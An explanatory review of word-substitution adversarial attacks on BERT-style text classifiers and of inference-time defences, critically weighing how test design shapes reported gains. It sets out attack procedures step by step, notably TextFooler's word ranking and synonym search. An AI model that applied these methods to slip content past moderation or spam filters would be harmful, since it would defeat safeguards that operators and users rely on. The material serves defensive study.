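# Correcting text classifiers' predictions under word-substitution attacks, and judging the reported gains

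## Word-substitution attacks and the correction of predictions at inference time

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels an email as spam or legitimate, and a moderation system labels a comment as acceptable or abusive. A wrong label can let spam into an inbox or get a harmless comment removed, so anyone who benefits from such errors has a reason to look for wordings that cause them. Researchers mostly test classifiers on public collections of film reviews (positive or negative) and news items (world, sports, business, science). They usually test BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018 and that others train further on labelled examples of a specific task.

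A word-substitution attack automates that search. It replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until the classifier switches from a correct label to a wrong one. The altered text is called an adversarial text. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example. A BERT sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it rated the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

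Defenders can retrain the classifier, or leave it unchanged and try to recover the right label when a text arrives. Several papers report that the second approach, inference-time correction, undoes most attacks. How much weight these reports deserve depends heavily on whether the attacker could query the correction while searching for substitutions, or only the classifier itself.

### What counts as an adversarial text

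Write f for the classifier and s for a text that it labels correctly. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, define an adversarial text s′ by two conditions:

f(s′) ≠ f(s) and sim(s, s′) ≥ t

Here sim is some measure of similarity and t is the minimum similarity that the attacker sets. Running the classifier is enough to check the first condition. To check the second, the attacks measure similarity in meaning with embedding models, which turn a word or a sentence into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

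To compare single words, most of this literature uses counter-fitted embeddings. Ordinary embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, which puts "good" near "bad". Counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, so that perfect synonyms should score 1 and perfect antonyms 0. To compare whole sentences, the attacks mostly use the Universal Sentence Encoder, which produces one vector per text. Both scores only approximate similarity in meaning, so human judges are needed to check whether high-scoring texts keep their meaning.

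### One attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later papers most often use for comparison. It is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters or training data but can submit texts and read back the label and confidence scores.

1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier. A word's importance is the fall in the correct label's score when the word is missing. If the deletion already changes the label, the rise in the new label's score counts too. Stop words such as "the" drop out of the list.
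2. List candidates. For the most important word, the attacker takes up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. Check constraints. A candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the sentence containing it must stay above a minimum sentence similarity.
4. Query the classifier with every variant that passed. If any of them changes the label, the attack ends and returns the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise the attacker keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most.
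5. Repeat from step 2 with the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

Hauser and colleagues point out that in step 3, TextFooler compares each new variant with the previous variant instead of the original, so a text's similarity to the original can fall well below the nominal threshold even though each substitution passes the check.

Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing 6.1% of the words. The attack took 1,134 queries per review, and the reviews averaged 215 words. To test how much the ranking of words contributes, they also attacked shorter film reviews, replacing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. So most of the drop in accuracy comes from knowing which words to replace, which the attacker learns only from the classifier's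 scores.

### Five attacks and their constraints

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a software library, on the observation that word-substitution attacks share four parts: a goal, a way of proposing changes, a set of constraints and a search method. The five attacks that recur in the literature on correction all try to make the classifier predict a wrong label. They differ mainly in their constraints and in the source of their candidate substitutions.

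The oldest of these attacks is the genetic attack of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. It keeps a population of 60 variants of the text and scores each by the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label the attacker wants. Higher-scoring variants are more likely to become parents. Each child takes every word at random from one of its two parents and then receives one further substitution. The process runs for at most 20 generations. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded against 97% of texts, compared with 52% for a greedy version without a population.

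The genetic attack needs many queries. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) counted 6,137 per text on Yelp reviews, against 743 for TextFooler and 273 for their own method. The genetic attack was also the least effective of the three, leaving BERT with 31.0% accuracy, against 6.6% for TextFooler and 5.1% for their method. Researchers still use the approach. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) evolves a population of texts towards a wrong label and closeness to the original text.

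Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) takes candidate replacements from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of synonyms. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) choose the synonym for each word that most lowers the correct label's probability. They then rank the replacements by multiplying this drop by a weight based on the word's saliency, which is how much the probability falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. PWWS can also replace the name of a person or place with the most frequent name of the same type that does not occur in texts of the correct class. The paper's definition of an adversarial text limits the size of the change, but the algorithm never checks a limit. TextAttack's code for PWWS doesn't check one either, and only prevents changes to stop words and repeated changes to the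 same word.

The remaining two attacks use BERT as a masked language model, a model trained to fill in hidden words from their context. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to generate replacements; it can also insert new words beside existing ones. A word that fits the context may still change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good", and they rely on a sentence-similarity threshold to catch such replacements. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible while BERT generates replacements, because, as Li and colleagues argue, a model that cannot see "cat" in "I like the cat" has no basis for ranking it above "dog". For sentiment tasks, they also use a dictionary to remove antonyms.

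Many later evaluations run these attacks from TextAttack, whose settings do not always match the original papers.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Constraints in the original paper | Constraints in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, of which a language model keeps 4 | Word distance at most 0.5; at most 20% of words changed (sentiment) | Same limits |
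| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Word cosine above 0.7; same part of speech; minimum sentence similarity | Word cosine at least 0.5; same part of speech; sentence cosine at least 0.878 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | No similarity threshold | No similarity threshold |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's proposals with the word visible | Antonym filter (sentiment); minimum sentence similarity; only the most important words | Sentence cosine at least 0.2; at most 40% of words changed; no antonym filter listed |
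| BAE | BERT's proposals with the word hidden; insertions | Sentence cosine at least 0.8; same part of speech for replacements | Sentence cosine at least 0.936; same part of speech; replacements only |

These settings strongly affect an attack's success rate, so the rate means little unless the constraints are also known. Hauser and colleagues ran the TextAttack versions of BERT-Attack and BAE against one BERT classifier on AG News, a collection of news items. BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.43% of texts and BAE on 14.27%. Not all of this gap comes from the threshold, because the two attacks differ in other ways too.

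### Retraining, correcting, detecting

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial texts with their correct labels. Early results were poor. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training set and found no gain against new attacks, although the retrained model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews. Morris and colleagues reported a larger gain in accuracy under attack with a smaller network, from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on ordinary text fell from 77.30% to 61.85%.

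A more thorough method generates new adversarial texts throughout training. When Hauser and colleagues tried it on AG News, TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 34.54%, but training took 160 hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary training.

Inference-time correction avoids that upfront computation and works on a classifier already in service. It can rewrite suspicious words before the classifier runs, or combine the classifier's outputs for several variants of the text afterwards. However, it adds computation to every classification. For example, a vote over eight variants requires running the classifier eight times for each incoming message, whether or not the message has been attacked. Some defenders use both approaches.

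Correction also requires more of a defence than detection does. A detector only decides whether somebody has tampered with a text. The operator may then reject the text, either by refusing to classify it or by passing it to a human moderator. A correction method has to produce the right label. With two labels, a detector that flagged only successful attacks would be enough, because the operator could switch the label of each flagged text. But if the detector also flagged tampered texts that the classifier still got right, switching their labels would make those predictions wrong. With four news topics, even a text correctly flagged as a successful attack has three other possible labels.

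### The measures

If a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 unattacked texts, its clean accuracy is 90%. The attacker tries only those 900, since the other 100 are already wrong, and changes the predicted labels of 720 to wrong ones. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that end in a wrong label, here 720/900, or 80%.

A correction then processes the 720 adversarial texts, restores the right label on 600 and leaves 120 wrong. The attack's success rate drops to 120/900, or 13.3%. Restored accuracy, the accuracy on attacked texts after the correction, is 780/900, or 86.7%. The 780 texts are the 600 restored ones and the 180 that the attack never flipped, assuming that the correction doesn't change the predictions on those 180.

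The denominator differs between papers. Jin and colleagues calculate accuracy after an attack over the whole sample, including texts the classifier got wrong before the attack, which would make the same result 78%. Hauser and colleagues also report the share of successful attacks that their correction reverts, which would be 600/720, or 83.3%.

A correction can harm ordinary texts without changing any of these figures. Suppose that on the 1,000 unattacked texts it makes 45 of the 900 correct labels wrong and fixes none of the 100 mistakes. Clean accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%, but the success rate stays at 13.3% because it counts only the texts that the attack flipped and the correction failed to restore. Nearly all the mail that a spam filter checks is unattacked, so those 45 may matter more than the 600.

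A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of untouched texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial. F1 combines precision P with the true positive rate R as 2PR/(P + R).

A detector's F1 depends on the share of adversarial texts in the test set. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has an F1 of about 92% when half the texts are adversarial. If only one message in a thousand is adversarial, the same detector flags, on average, about 50 untouched messages and 0.9 adversarial ones per thousand, so its F1 is below 4%.

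### Three kinds of test

All these measures also depend on which system the attacker queried. In a static test, the attack runs against the unprotected classifier, and the evaluator then passes the finished adversarial texts through the defence. The attack stops as soon as the unprotected classifier makes an error, so it doesn't search for a text whose prediction the defence would also fail to correct.

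In a whole-system test, an existing attack such as TextFooler queries the classifier and its correction together. The attack then uses the corrected output to rank words by importance, select replacements and determine when to stop.

An adaptive attack is one redesigned to exploit the weaknesses of a particular defence. For instance, if the defence replaces rare words with common ones, the attack might try only common words as substitutes.

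## Replacing rare words with common ones

Word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, many of which seldom or never appear in the classifier's training data. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) bases a defence on this tendency. The method, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), replaces a text's rare words with common near-synonyms and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes. It uses word counts from the training set and two sources of synonyms, and requires neither changes to the trained classifier nor a second neural network.

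### The frequency gap

Mozes and colleagues measured the tendency in four attacks on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT: PWWS, the genetic attack and two simple baselines that pick words in the text at random. The random baseline replaces each chosen word with a random WordNet synonym, while the prioritised baseline uses the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence in the right label.

The authors took the natural logarithm of how often each replaced word and each substitute appeared in the training set. A difference of 1 on this scale means that one word is about 2.7 times as common as the other. On IMDb, the words that PWWS replaced averaged 6.9 and their substitutes 4.4, a difference in frequency of about twelve times. On SST-2, a collection of short extracts from film reviews, the averages were 4.8 and 2.9.

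The paper also gives the gap as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. For PWWS, d was 1.0 on IMDb and 0.9 on SST-2; for the genetic attack, it was 1.3 and 1.2. Some of the substitutes never occur in the training set. Excluding these left d large on IMDb (0.9 for PWWS, 1.2 for the genetic attack) but lowered it to 0.4 for both attacks on SST-2. Much of the gap on SST-2, which has shorter texts, therefore comes from words the classifier had never seen.

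The random attack showed the widest gap on both datasets (d = 1.6 on IMDb), although it doesn't use the classifier. This suggests the gap comes mainly from the source of synonyms. Most words in running text are common, and a synonym drawn at random from a dictionary is usually less common. PWWS, which searches using the classifier's scores, produced more common substitutes than the random attack. An attack that takes its substitutes from another source may therefore show a smaller gap, or none.

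### How the method works

φ(w) is the log count of a word w, and f(X)_y is the probability the classifier assigns to label y on text X. FGWS has two thresholds, δ for word frequency and γ for confidence.

1. Classify the text X and note the predicted label y.
2. Mark every word x with φ(x) < δ.
3. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. The authors set K to the average number of WordNet synonyms per word, which gave 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2.
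4. Take the candidate with the highest count. If it is more frequent than x, put it in place of x.
5. Classify the resulting text X′. If f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ, flag X as adversarial.

To correct the prediction and not just detect the attack, the operator uses the label of X′. The whole procedure runs the classifier twice.

In the paper's example, RoBERTa rates "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the rating becomes negative at 56.3%. FGWS replaces the two rare words with "smart" and "sweet", which brings the positive rating back to 99.9%. Confidence in the negative label therefore falls by about 56 percentage points, which step 5 compares with γ. The authors mainly compared FGWS with DISP, which uses BERT-based models trained on altered texts to find and restore replaced words.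 DISP turned the attacked text into "the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa rated positive at 79.3%.

FGWS can correct a prediction without restoring the original word. In "first good then bothersome", the genetic attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling", which changed RoBERTa's prediction from negative to positive. FGWS then replaced "galling" with "annoying", and RoBERTa classified the result as negative with 91.3% confidence, compared with 74.5% for the original.

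Setting the thresholds requires some adversarial texts. To choose δ, the authors ran the prioritised attack on validation texts held apart from the training and test sets, then compared detection at every tenth percentile of word frequency from 0 to 100. They set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts, and they repeated the tuning for each combination of classifier and dataset. A defender can therefore tune FGWS without having seen the attack it will face. In this test, though, the tuning attack closely resembled PWWS, since both take their synonyms from WordNet, and FGWS also takes some of its synonyms from there.

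### Results in a static test

Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with DISP on 2,000 IMDb reviews and the whole SST-2 test set of 1,821 texts. RoBERTa's clean accuracy was 93.4% on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2. Accuracy in the table covers all texts, including those RoBERTa misclassified before the attack.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy under attack | Restored by DISP | Restored by FGWS | Attacks detected by DISP | Attacks detected by FGWS |
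|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 87.3% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 63.6% | 83.5% |
| IMDb, prioritised | 41.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 92.0% |
| IMDb, genetic | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| SST-2, random | 87.2% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% | 61.3% |
| SST-2, prioritised | 68.9% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
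| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 59.6% | 65.6% |

FGWS restored about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the PWWS attack on IMDb. Its weakest result was against the genetic attack on SST-2, where it restored less than two fifths and barely improved on DISP. It wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered texts on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2, about the same as DISP.

On both datasets, FGWS was best at detecting the prioritised attack, which the authors had tuned it on. The tuning may explain this, but so may the frequency gap, which on IMDb was wider for the prioritised attack (d = 1.5) than for PWWS or the genetic attack.

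The restored accuracies come from classifying the texts after the replacements, so they don't directly depend on γ. Applying the same procedure to unattacked texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on them by 0.2 percentage points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. These are net changes, so newly misclassified texts can offset newly corrected ones. An operator who rejects flagged texts instead of relabeling them loses much more, because about one in ten unattacked texts is also rejected. A stricter limit on false alarms reduces that loss but also catches fewer attacks. With limits of 1% and 5%, the detection rate ranged from 33.6% to 90.0% on IMDb and from 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the limit.

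To see how much the frequency counts contribute, the authors attacked two older types of neural network, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent one (LSTM). They compared FGWS with a baseline that replaces only words missing from the training set, each with a random related word that does occur there. Under PWWS on IMDb, the CNN's accuracy was 10.2%. The baseline raised it to 27.4% and FGWS to 70.2%. The difference was smaller on SST-2, where unseen words account for more of the gap. There the baseline raised the CNN's accuracy from 28.1% to 47.4%, and FGWS raised it to 58.1%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the most frequent candidate, because FGWS also replaces rare words that do occur in the training set.

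The LSTM lost the most clean accuracy on SST-2, 2.9 points, but gained 1.0 point on IMDb. The CNN lost 1.8 points on SST-2 and nothing on IMDb.

Among the errors the paper prints is an IMDb review that had not been attacked, in which a fan recommends a concert DVD "wholeheartedly". FGWS replaced that word with "disagree" and "consolation" with "win", and the classifier's prediction changed from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative. FGWS probably chose "disagree" because the GloVe vectors used here were not counter-fitted.

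FGWS missed other attacks because the substitute was not rare enough. In a negative IMDb review, the genetic attack changed one word, "old", to "ancient", and the classifier then labelled the review positive with 53.5% confidence. "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training reviews and "old" about 3,100 times. FGWS therefore left the review unchanged, and its label stayed wrong.

### Attacks whose substitutes are common

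None of the four attacks in that test took its candidate substitutes from a masked language model. Hauser and colleagues studied four attacks on BERT, two of which use such a model. They counted how often the original words and their substitutes occur in the training set, and the table gives the median counts.

| Attack | AG News, original word | AG News, substitute | Yelp, original word | Yelp, substitute |
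|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

The substitutes in BERT-Attack are nearly as common as the words they replace. A defence that acts only on words below a frequency threshold would leave most of them in place, unless the threshold were so high that the defence also rewrote much of every ordinary text. BAE also uses a masked language model but had the rarest substitutes on AG News, so the model alone can't explain why BERT-Attack's substitutes are so common. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the attacks' constraints explain the difference. BERT-Attack has the loosest similarity requirements of the four, which may let it find common words that are effective. The other attacks have to choose among more similar words and, on this account, succeed with those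 that the classifier hasn't learned.

A common substitute can still mislead a classifier if it is associated with the wrong label. Hauser and colleagues found that on Yelp, 75% of the words BERT-Attack replaced had their highest relative frequency in texts of the correct class, compared with only 36% of its substitutes. FGWS can't detect this change because it uses a word's overall count, not its count in each class.

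Mozes and colleagues acknowledge that FGWS may not work where the frequency gap is smaller. In preliminary experiments, they allowed their attacks to use only substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. This weakened the attacks substantially because it left them fewer candidates, though the paper gives no figures. However, those attacks already had a limited list of synonyms. BERT-Attack has a larger pool and succeeds mostly with common words, but its check on meaning is much weaker. An attacker who can query the defence could also learn which substitutes it does not replace, and FGWS did poorly when Wang, Xiong and He (2021) let attacks query it in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*.

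People who write adversarial texts by hand rely on rare words far less than automated attacks do. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 attempts by 43 crowdworkers to mislead RoBERTa on IMDb reviews, alongside automated attacks on the same reviews. They kept only texts that other workers judged to preserve the sentiment. The crowdworkers' substitutes were on average 0.6 log units less frequent than the original words (d = 0.2). The gap was 2.5 for TextFooler, 2.0 for BAE and 1.5 for the genetic attack, with d between 0.5 and 0.8. In the crowdworkers' successful attempts, d was only 0.1. A spammer who rewords a message by hand may therefore leave FGWS few rare words to replace, although this evidence comes from only 170 attempts on one dataset.

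### Independent tests

Other researchers have since used FGWS as a baseline for their own detectors. They benefit if FGWS does poorly, but that incentive doesn't explain how their results differ between attacks.

In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) ran a static test of FGWS with the false positive rate fixed at 10%. They tuned it separately on validation texts from each attack, which is more generous than the original tuning. On AG News with BERT, FGWS detected 91.0% of PWWS texts and 82.4% of TextFooler texts, but only about 64% of texts from BAE and from a version of TextFooler with stricter similarity constraints. On SST-2, it detected 79.9% of PWWS texts and 34.7% of BAE texts. They attribute the lower rates to the method's reliance on rare words, since BAE and the stricter TextFooler make subtler changes.

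For BAE, the counts from Hauser and colleagues do not fit that explanation well. They ran BAE on the same dataset, also with TextAttack's code and BERT as the target, and found a median count of 4 for its substitutes, so FGWS should have had plenty of rare words to replace. A more likely reason is that FGWS also assumes that a common synonym of the substitute will mean roughly what the original word meant, while BAE chooses words that fit the context and need not be synonyms of the original. In the data of Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, the average cosine distance between original and substitute (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.69 for BAE, 0.57 for TextFooler and 0.44 for the genetic attack. If the attack replaces "good" with an unrelated rare word, the most common synonym of that word will usually be unrelated to "good" as well.

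The same assumption may explain why FGWS works better against PWWS than against TextFooler. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) reports tests on AG News and IMDb with four classifiers, each with 500 adversarial and 500 unaltered texts. In all eight combinations, FGWS had a lower F1 on TextFooler than on PWWS. The difference was small for BERT on AG News (86.8% and 88.5%) but large for a CNN on IMDb (70.5% and 90.1%). Rarity is very unlikely to be the cause, since the medians that Hauser and colleagues report are about as low for TextFooler as for PWWS. The paper suggests that FGWS does well against PWWS because both look up synonyms in WordNet, so the replacements FGWS considers often include the word that PWWS removed. If so, the main results of Mozes and colleagues partly reflect this shared use of WordNet and would not carry over to an attack that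 takes its words from another source.

Yoo and colleagues also tried attacks that keep replacing words after the label changes, until the classifier is more confident in the wrong label. FGWS detected these slightly better than the ordinary versions, presumably because they change more words. But Yoo and colleagues designed these attacks to evade their own detector, which examines the classifier's internal features, so the result is no evidence of how FGWS would fare against an attack designed to evade FGWS.

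The method is not suited to attacks that misspell words. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses FGWS as a baseline but notes that it suits only word-level attacks. A misspelled word is rare, but it often has no entry in a synonym list.

### One code for every synonym

FGWS replaces only rare words, so it does not correct a swap between two common synonyms. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a method that covers these swaps too. It groups the vocabulary into clusters of synonyms and replaces every word with its cluster's code, during both training and classification.

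The algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. For each word without a code, it looks up at most ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embedding. If any neighbour already has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest one that does. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. All its neighbours that still lack a code then receive the same one. Because common words come first, each cluster's code is its most frequent word.

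E(x) is the encoded version of a text x. If an attacker turns x into x′ by replacing words only with others from the same cluster, the encoded text doesn't change, so E(x′) = E(x) and f(E(x′)) = f(E(x)). No number of queries will find a successful substitution inside a cluster. But each word belongs to exactly one cluster, and two near-synonyms can end up in different ones. Swapping them changes the encoded text and may still change the label.

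An operator cannot add synonym encoding to a classifier already in service, because the classifier has to learn from encoded texts. Encoding is closer to a training method, and Wang and colleagues could test it more strictly, using a whole-system test with 200 correctly classified texts for each model and dataset. The table gives BERT's accuracy with and without encoding, on untouched texts and under PWWS. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

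| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, encoded | PWWS, ordinary | PWWS, adversarial training | PWWS, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 52.2% | 89.3% |
| AG News | 94.6% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7% | 76.2% | 34.3% | 47.5% | 66.8% |

On IMDb, the encoded BERT also scored 89.3% under the genetic attack and under a third, greedy attack, so none of the three had much effect. The choice of synonyms may have helped. Wang and colleagues built the synonym sets for all methods from counter-fitted vectors, which they also used to define the clusters. If "all methods" includes the attacks, most of the available substitutions stayed inside a cluster. An attack that takes its words from WordNet or BERT would probably cross cluster boundaries more often, but the paper doesn't report one.

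The same paper shows how much the choice of test can matter. On AG News, the authors tested BERT on texts that PWWS had generated to attack an ordinary CNN. The ordinary and encoded BERT models both scored 90.5%, so encoding appears to bring no benefit on these texts. When PWWS attacked each BERT model directly, encoding raised the score by about 20 percentage points.

Frequency matters here as well, but for a different reason than in FGWS. The order in which the vocabulary is processed determines where the cluster boundaries fall, and a bad order can split a group of synonyms between two codes. Using a random order hardly changed clean accuracy but made the defence much weaker. Ordering only the most frequent words by frequency, 400 for BERT and 5,000 for the CNN and LSTM models, was enough to restore good protection.

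Merging words also discards distinctions between them, and Hauser and colleagues object that this limits what the network can express. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) calls the method too restrictive, because the classifier trains only on texts with fixed substitutions and may then receive encoded texts far from any of them. Wang and colleagues tested the concern by replacing 10% of the words in AG News texts with arbitrary words, which lowered an ordinary CNN's accuracy by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence about other tasks, because a news item contains many words that reveal its topic, whereas the verdict of a short review may depend on one adjective. The drop in clean accuracy is more direct evidence, and for BERT it was largest on IMDb, the only sentiment dataset of the three.

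## Random synonym replacement and the claim of success rates below 5%

Synonym encoding gives each word one fixed replacement. Hauser and colleagues instead replace words at random, first in the training texts and then in every text the classifier receives. In their 2021 paper, they report that these two steps reduce the success rates of several well-known attacks on BERT to below 5%. Without them, the TextFooler attack succeeded on 84.99% of AG News items and 90.47% of Yelp reviews. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2023) published a five-page version at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, under the title *Bert is Robust! A Case Against Word Substitution-Based Adversarial Attacks*.

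Part of the reported fall in attack success rates comes from restricting the substitutes that three of the four attacks could use, not from the defence. This restriction alone stopped most of those attacks. The two defensive steps account for the rest, but the evidence is stronger for retraining, because the attacks could query the retrained classifier. The replacement step at inference time was tested only on finished adversarial texts.

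### Training on randomly altered texts

The first step is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training texts. Each copy keeps the original text's label but has 40% of its words replaced with random near-synonyms. A near-synonym is any word whose cosine similarity to the original word in the counter-fitted embedding is at least a set threshold (0.5 in the main tests).

No attack runs during training, so the copies only approximate what an attack would produce, but they are faster to make. The training set doubles in size, and each pass over AG News takes about three times as long as in ordinary training. All twelve passes still took only 5 hours 33 minutes, compared with 160 hours for adversarial training that generates new attacks throughout.

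On AG News, the slower method gave better protection. TextFooler's success rate was 34.54% against it, compared with 52.37% after augmentation, and it also did better against the other two attacks, PWWS and BERT-Attack. But the slower method lowered clean accuracy from 94.57% to 92.83%, while augmentation raised it slightly, to 94.82%.

On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded on 29.79% of texts after augmentation and 59.52% after adversarial training, although Hauser and colleagues stopped the adversarial training after five passes, before it had converged. They also tried the simplest form of adversarial training, adding 179,335 finished TextFooler texts to the Yelp training set. TextFooler's success rate then rose from 90.47% to 95.12%. They suspect that the classifier learns little from these texts because Yelp reviews are so easy to attack. Of the added texts, 26% differed from the original by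 only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News.

### Adding up logits over eight variants

The second step, which the authors call post-processing, is the inference-time correction.

1. Make eight copies of the incoming text.
2. In each copy, pick 40% of the words at random, leaving out stop words, and replace each with a random near-synonym.
3. Run the classifier on all eight variants and record the logits, the raw scores for each label.
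4. Add up the logits for each label and predict the label with the largest total.

With N variants x₁, …, x_N, and l_k(x_i) for the logit of label k on variant x_i, the prediction is

ŷ = argmax_k Σᵢ l_k(xᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

Suppose an attack has made a classifier label a sports item as business. To keep the sum short, take three variants instead of eight and assume the other two news topics score low throughout.

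| Variant | Sports logit | Business logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

The correction predicts sports, whereas a majority vote would have predicted business, because the classifier labels two of the three variants as business. Adding logits takes account of how strongly the classifier favours a label on each variant, so one clear result can outweigh two narrow ones. This can cause an incorrect prediction when the clear result is wrong.

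*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, averages the logits instead of adding them. The predicted label is the same either way, since dividing every total by the number of variants doesn't change which is largest. The benchmark uses many more variants, 100 for AG News and 16 for IMDb.

Hauser and colleagues justify the sum through the difference between the correct label's logit and that of a wrong label j:

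g_j(x) = l_correct(x) − l_j(x)

Ideally, the defence would average this difference over every possible variant X of the incoming text. It would restore the correct label if E[g_j(X)] ≥ 0 for every wrong label j. There are far too many variants to run them all, so the defence estimates the averages from N of them. The estimates are unbiased for any N, and a larger N makes them less noisy.

Extra variants therefore help only where the true average favours the correct label, and make the error more certain where it favours a wrong one. This may be why the number of variants made little difference in the tests. Going from 4 variants to 32 increased the share of successful TextFooler attacks that the correction reversed from 92.13% to 92.97% on AG News. The largest gain was for BERT-Attack on Yelp, from 68.56% to 71.31%. An operator could halve the computation by running four variants instead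 of eight and still reverse nearly as many attacks.

### How much each change contributed

Hauser and colleagues required PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE to use only substitutes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, a constraint TextFooler already had. The table gives attack success rates on AG News as each change takes effect.

| Attack | Original attack | With the word constraint | After augmentation | After correction |
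|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 84.99% | 52.37% | 3.93% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 10.73% | 2.55% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 18.61% | about 3.73% |

The correction reversed 79.94% of BERT-Attack's successful attacks, which gives the final figure: 18.61% × (1 − 0.7994) ≈ 3.73%. The same calculation reproduces the final figures for TextFooler and PWWS. The final rates therefore exclude any text on which the attack failed but which the classifier mislabeled after the random replacement.

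Subtracting each column from the one before it gives the contribution of each change, in percentage points.

| Attack | Word constraint | Augmentation | Correction | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0 | 32.62 | 48.44 | 81.06 |
| PWWS | 48.57 | 5.65 | 8.18 | 62.40 |
| BERT-Attack | 58.71 | 2.11 | 14.88 | 75.70 |

The constraint accounts for about 78% of the total fall in success rate for both PWWS and BERT-Attack. The correction accounts for 13% of the fall for PWWS and 20% for BERT-Attack, and augmentation accounts for 9% and 3%, respectively. BAE initially succeeded on only 14.27% of AG News texts, and the constraint brought that rate close to zero without the defence.

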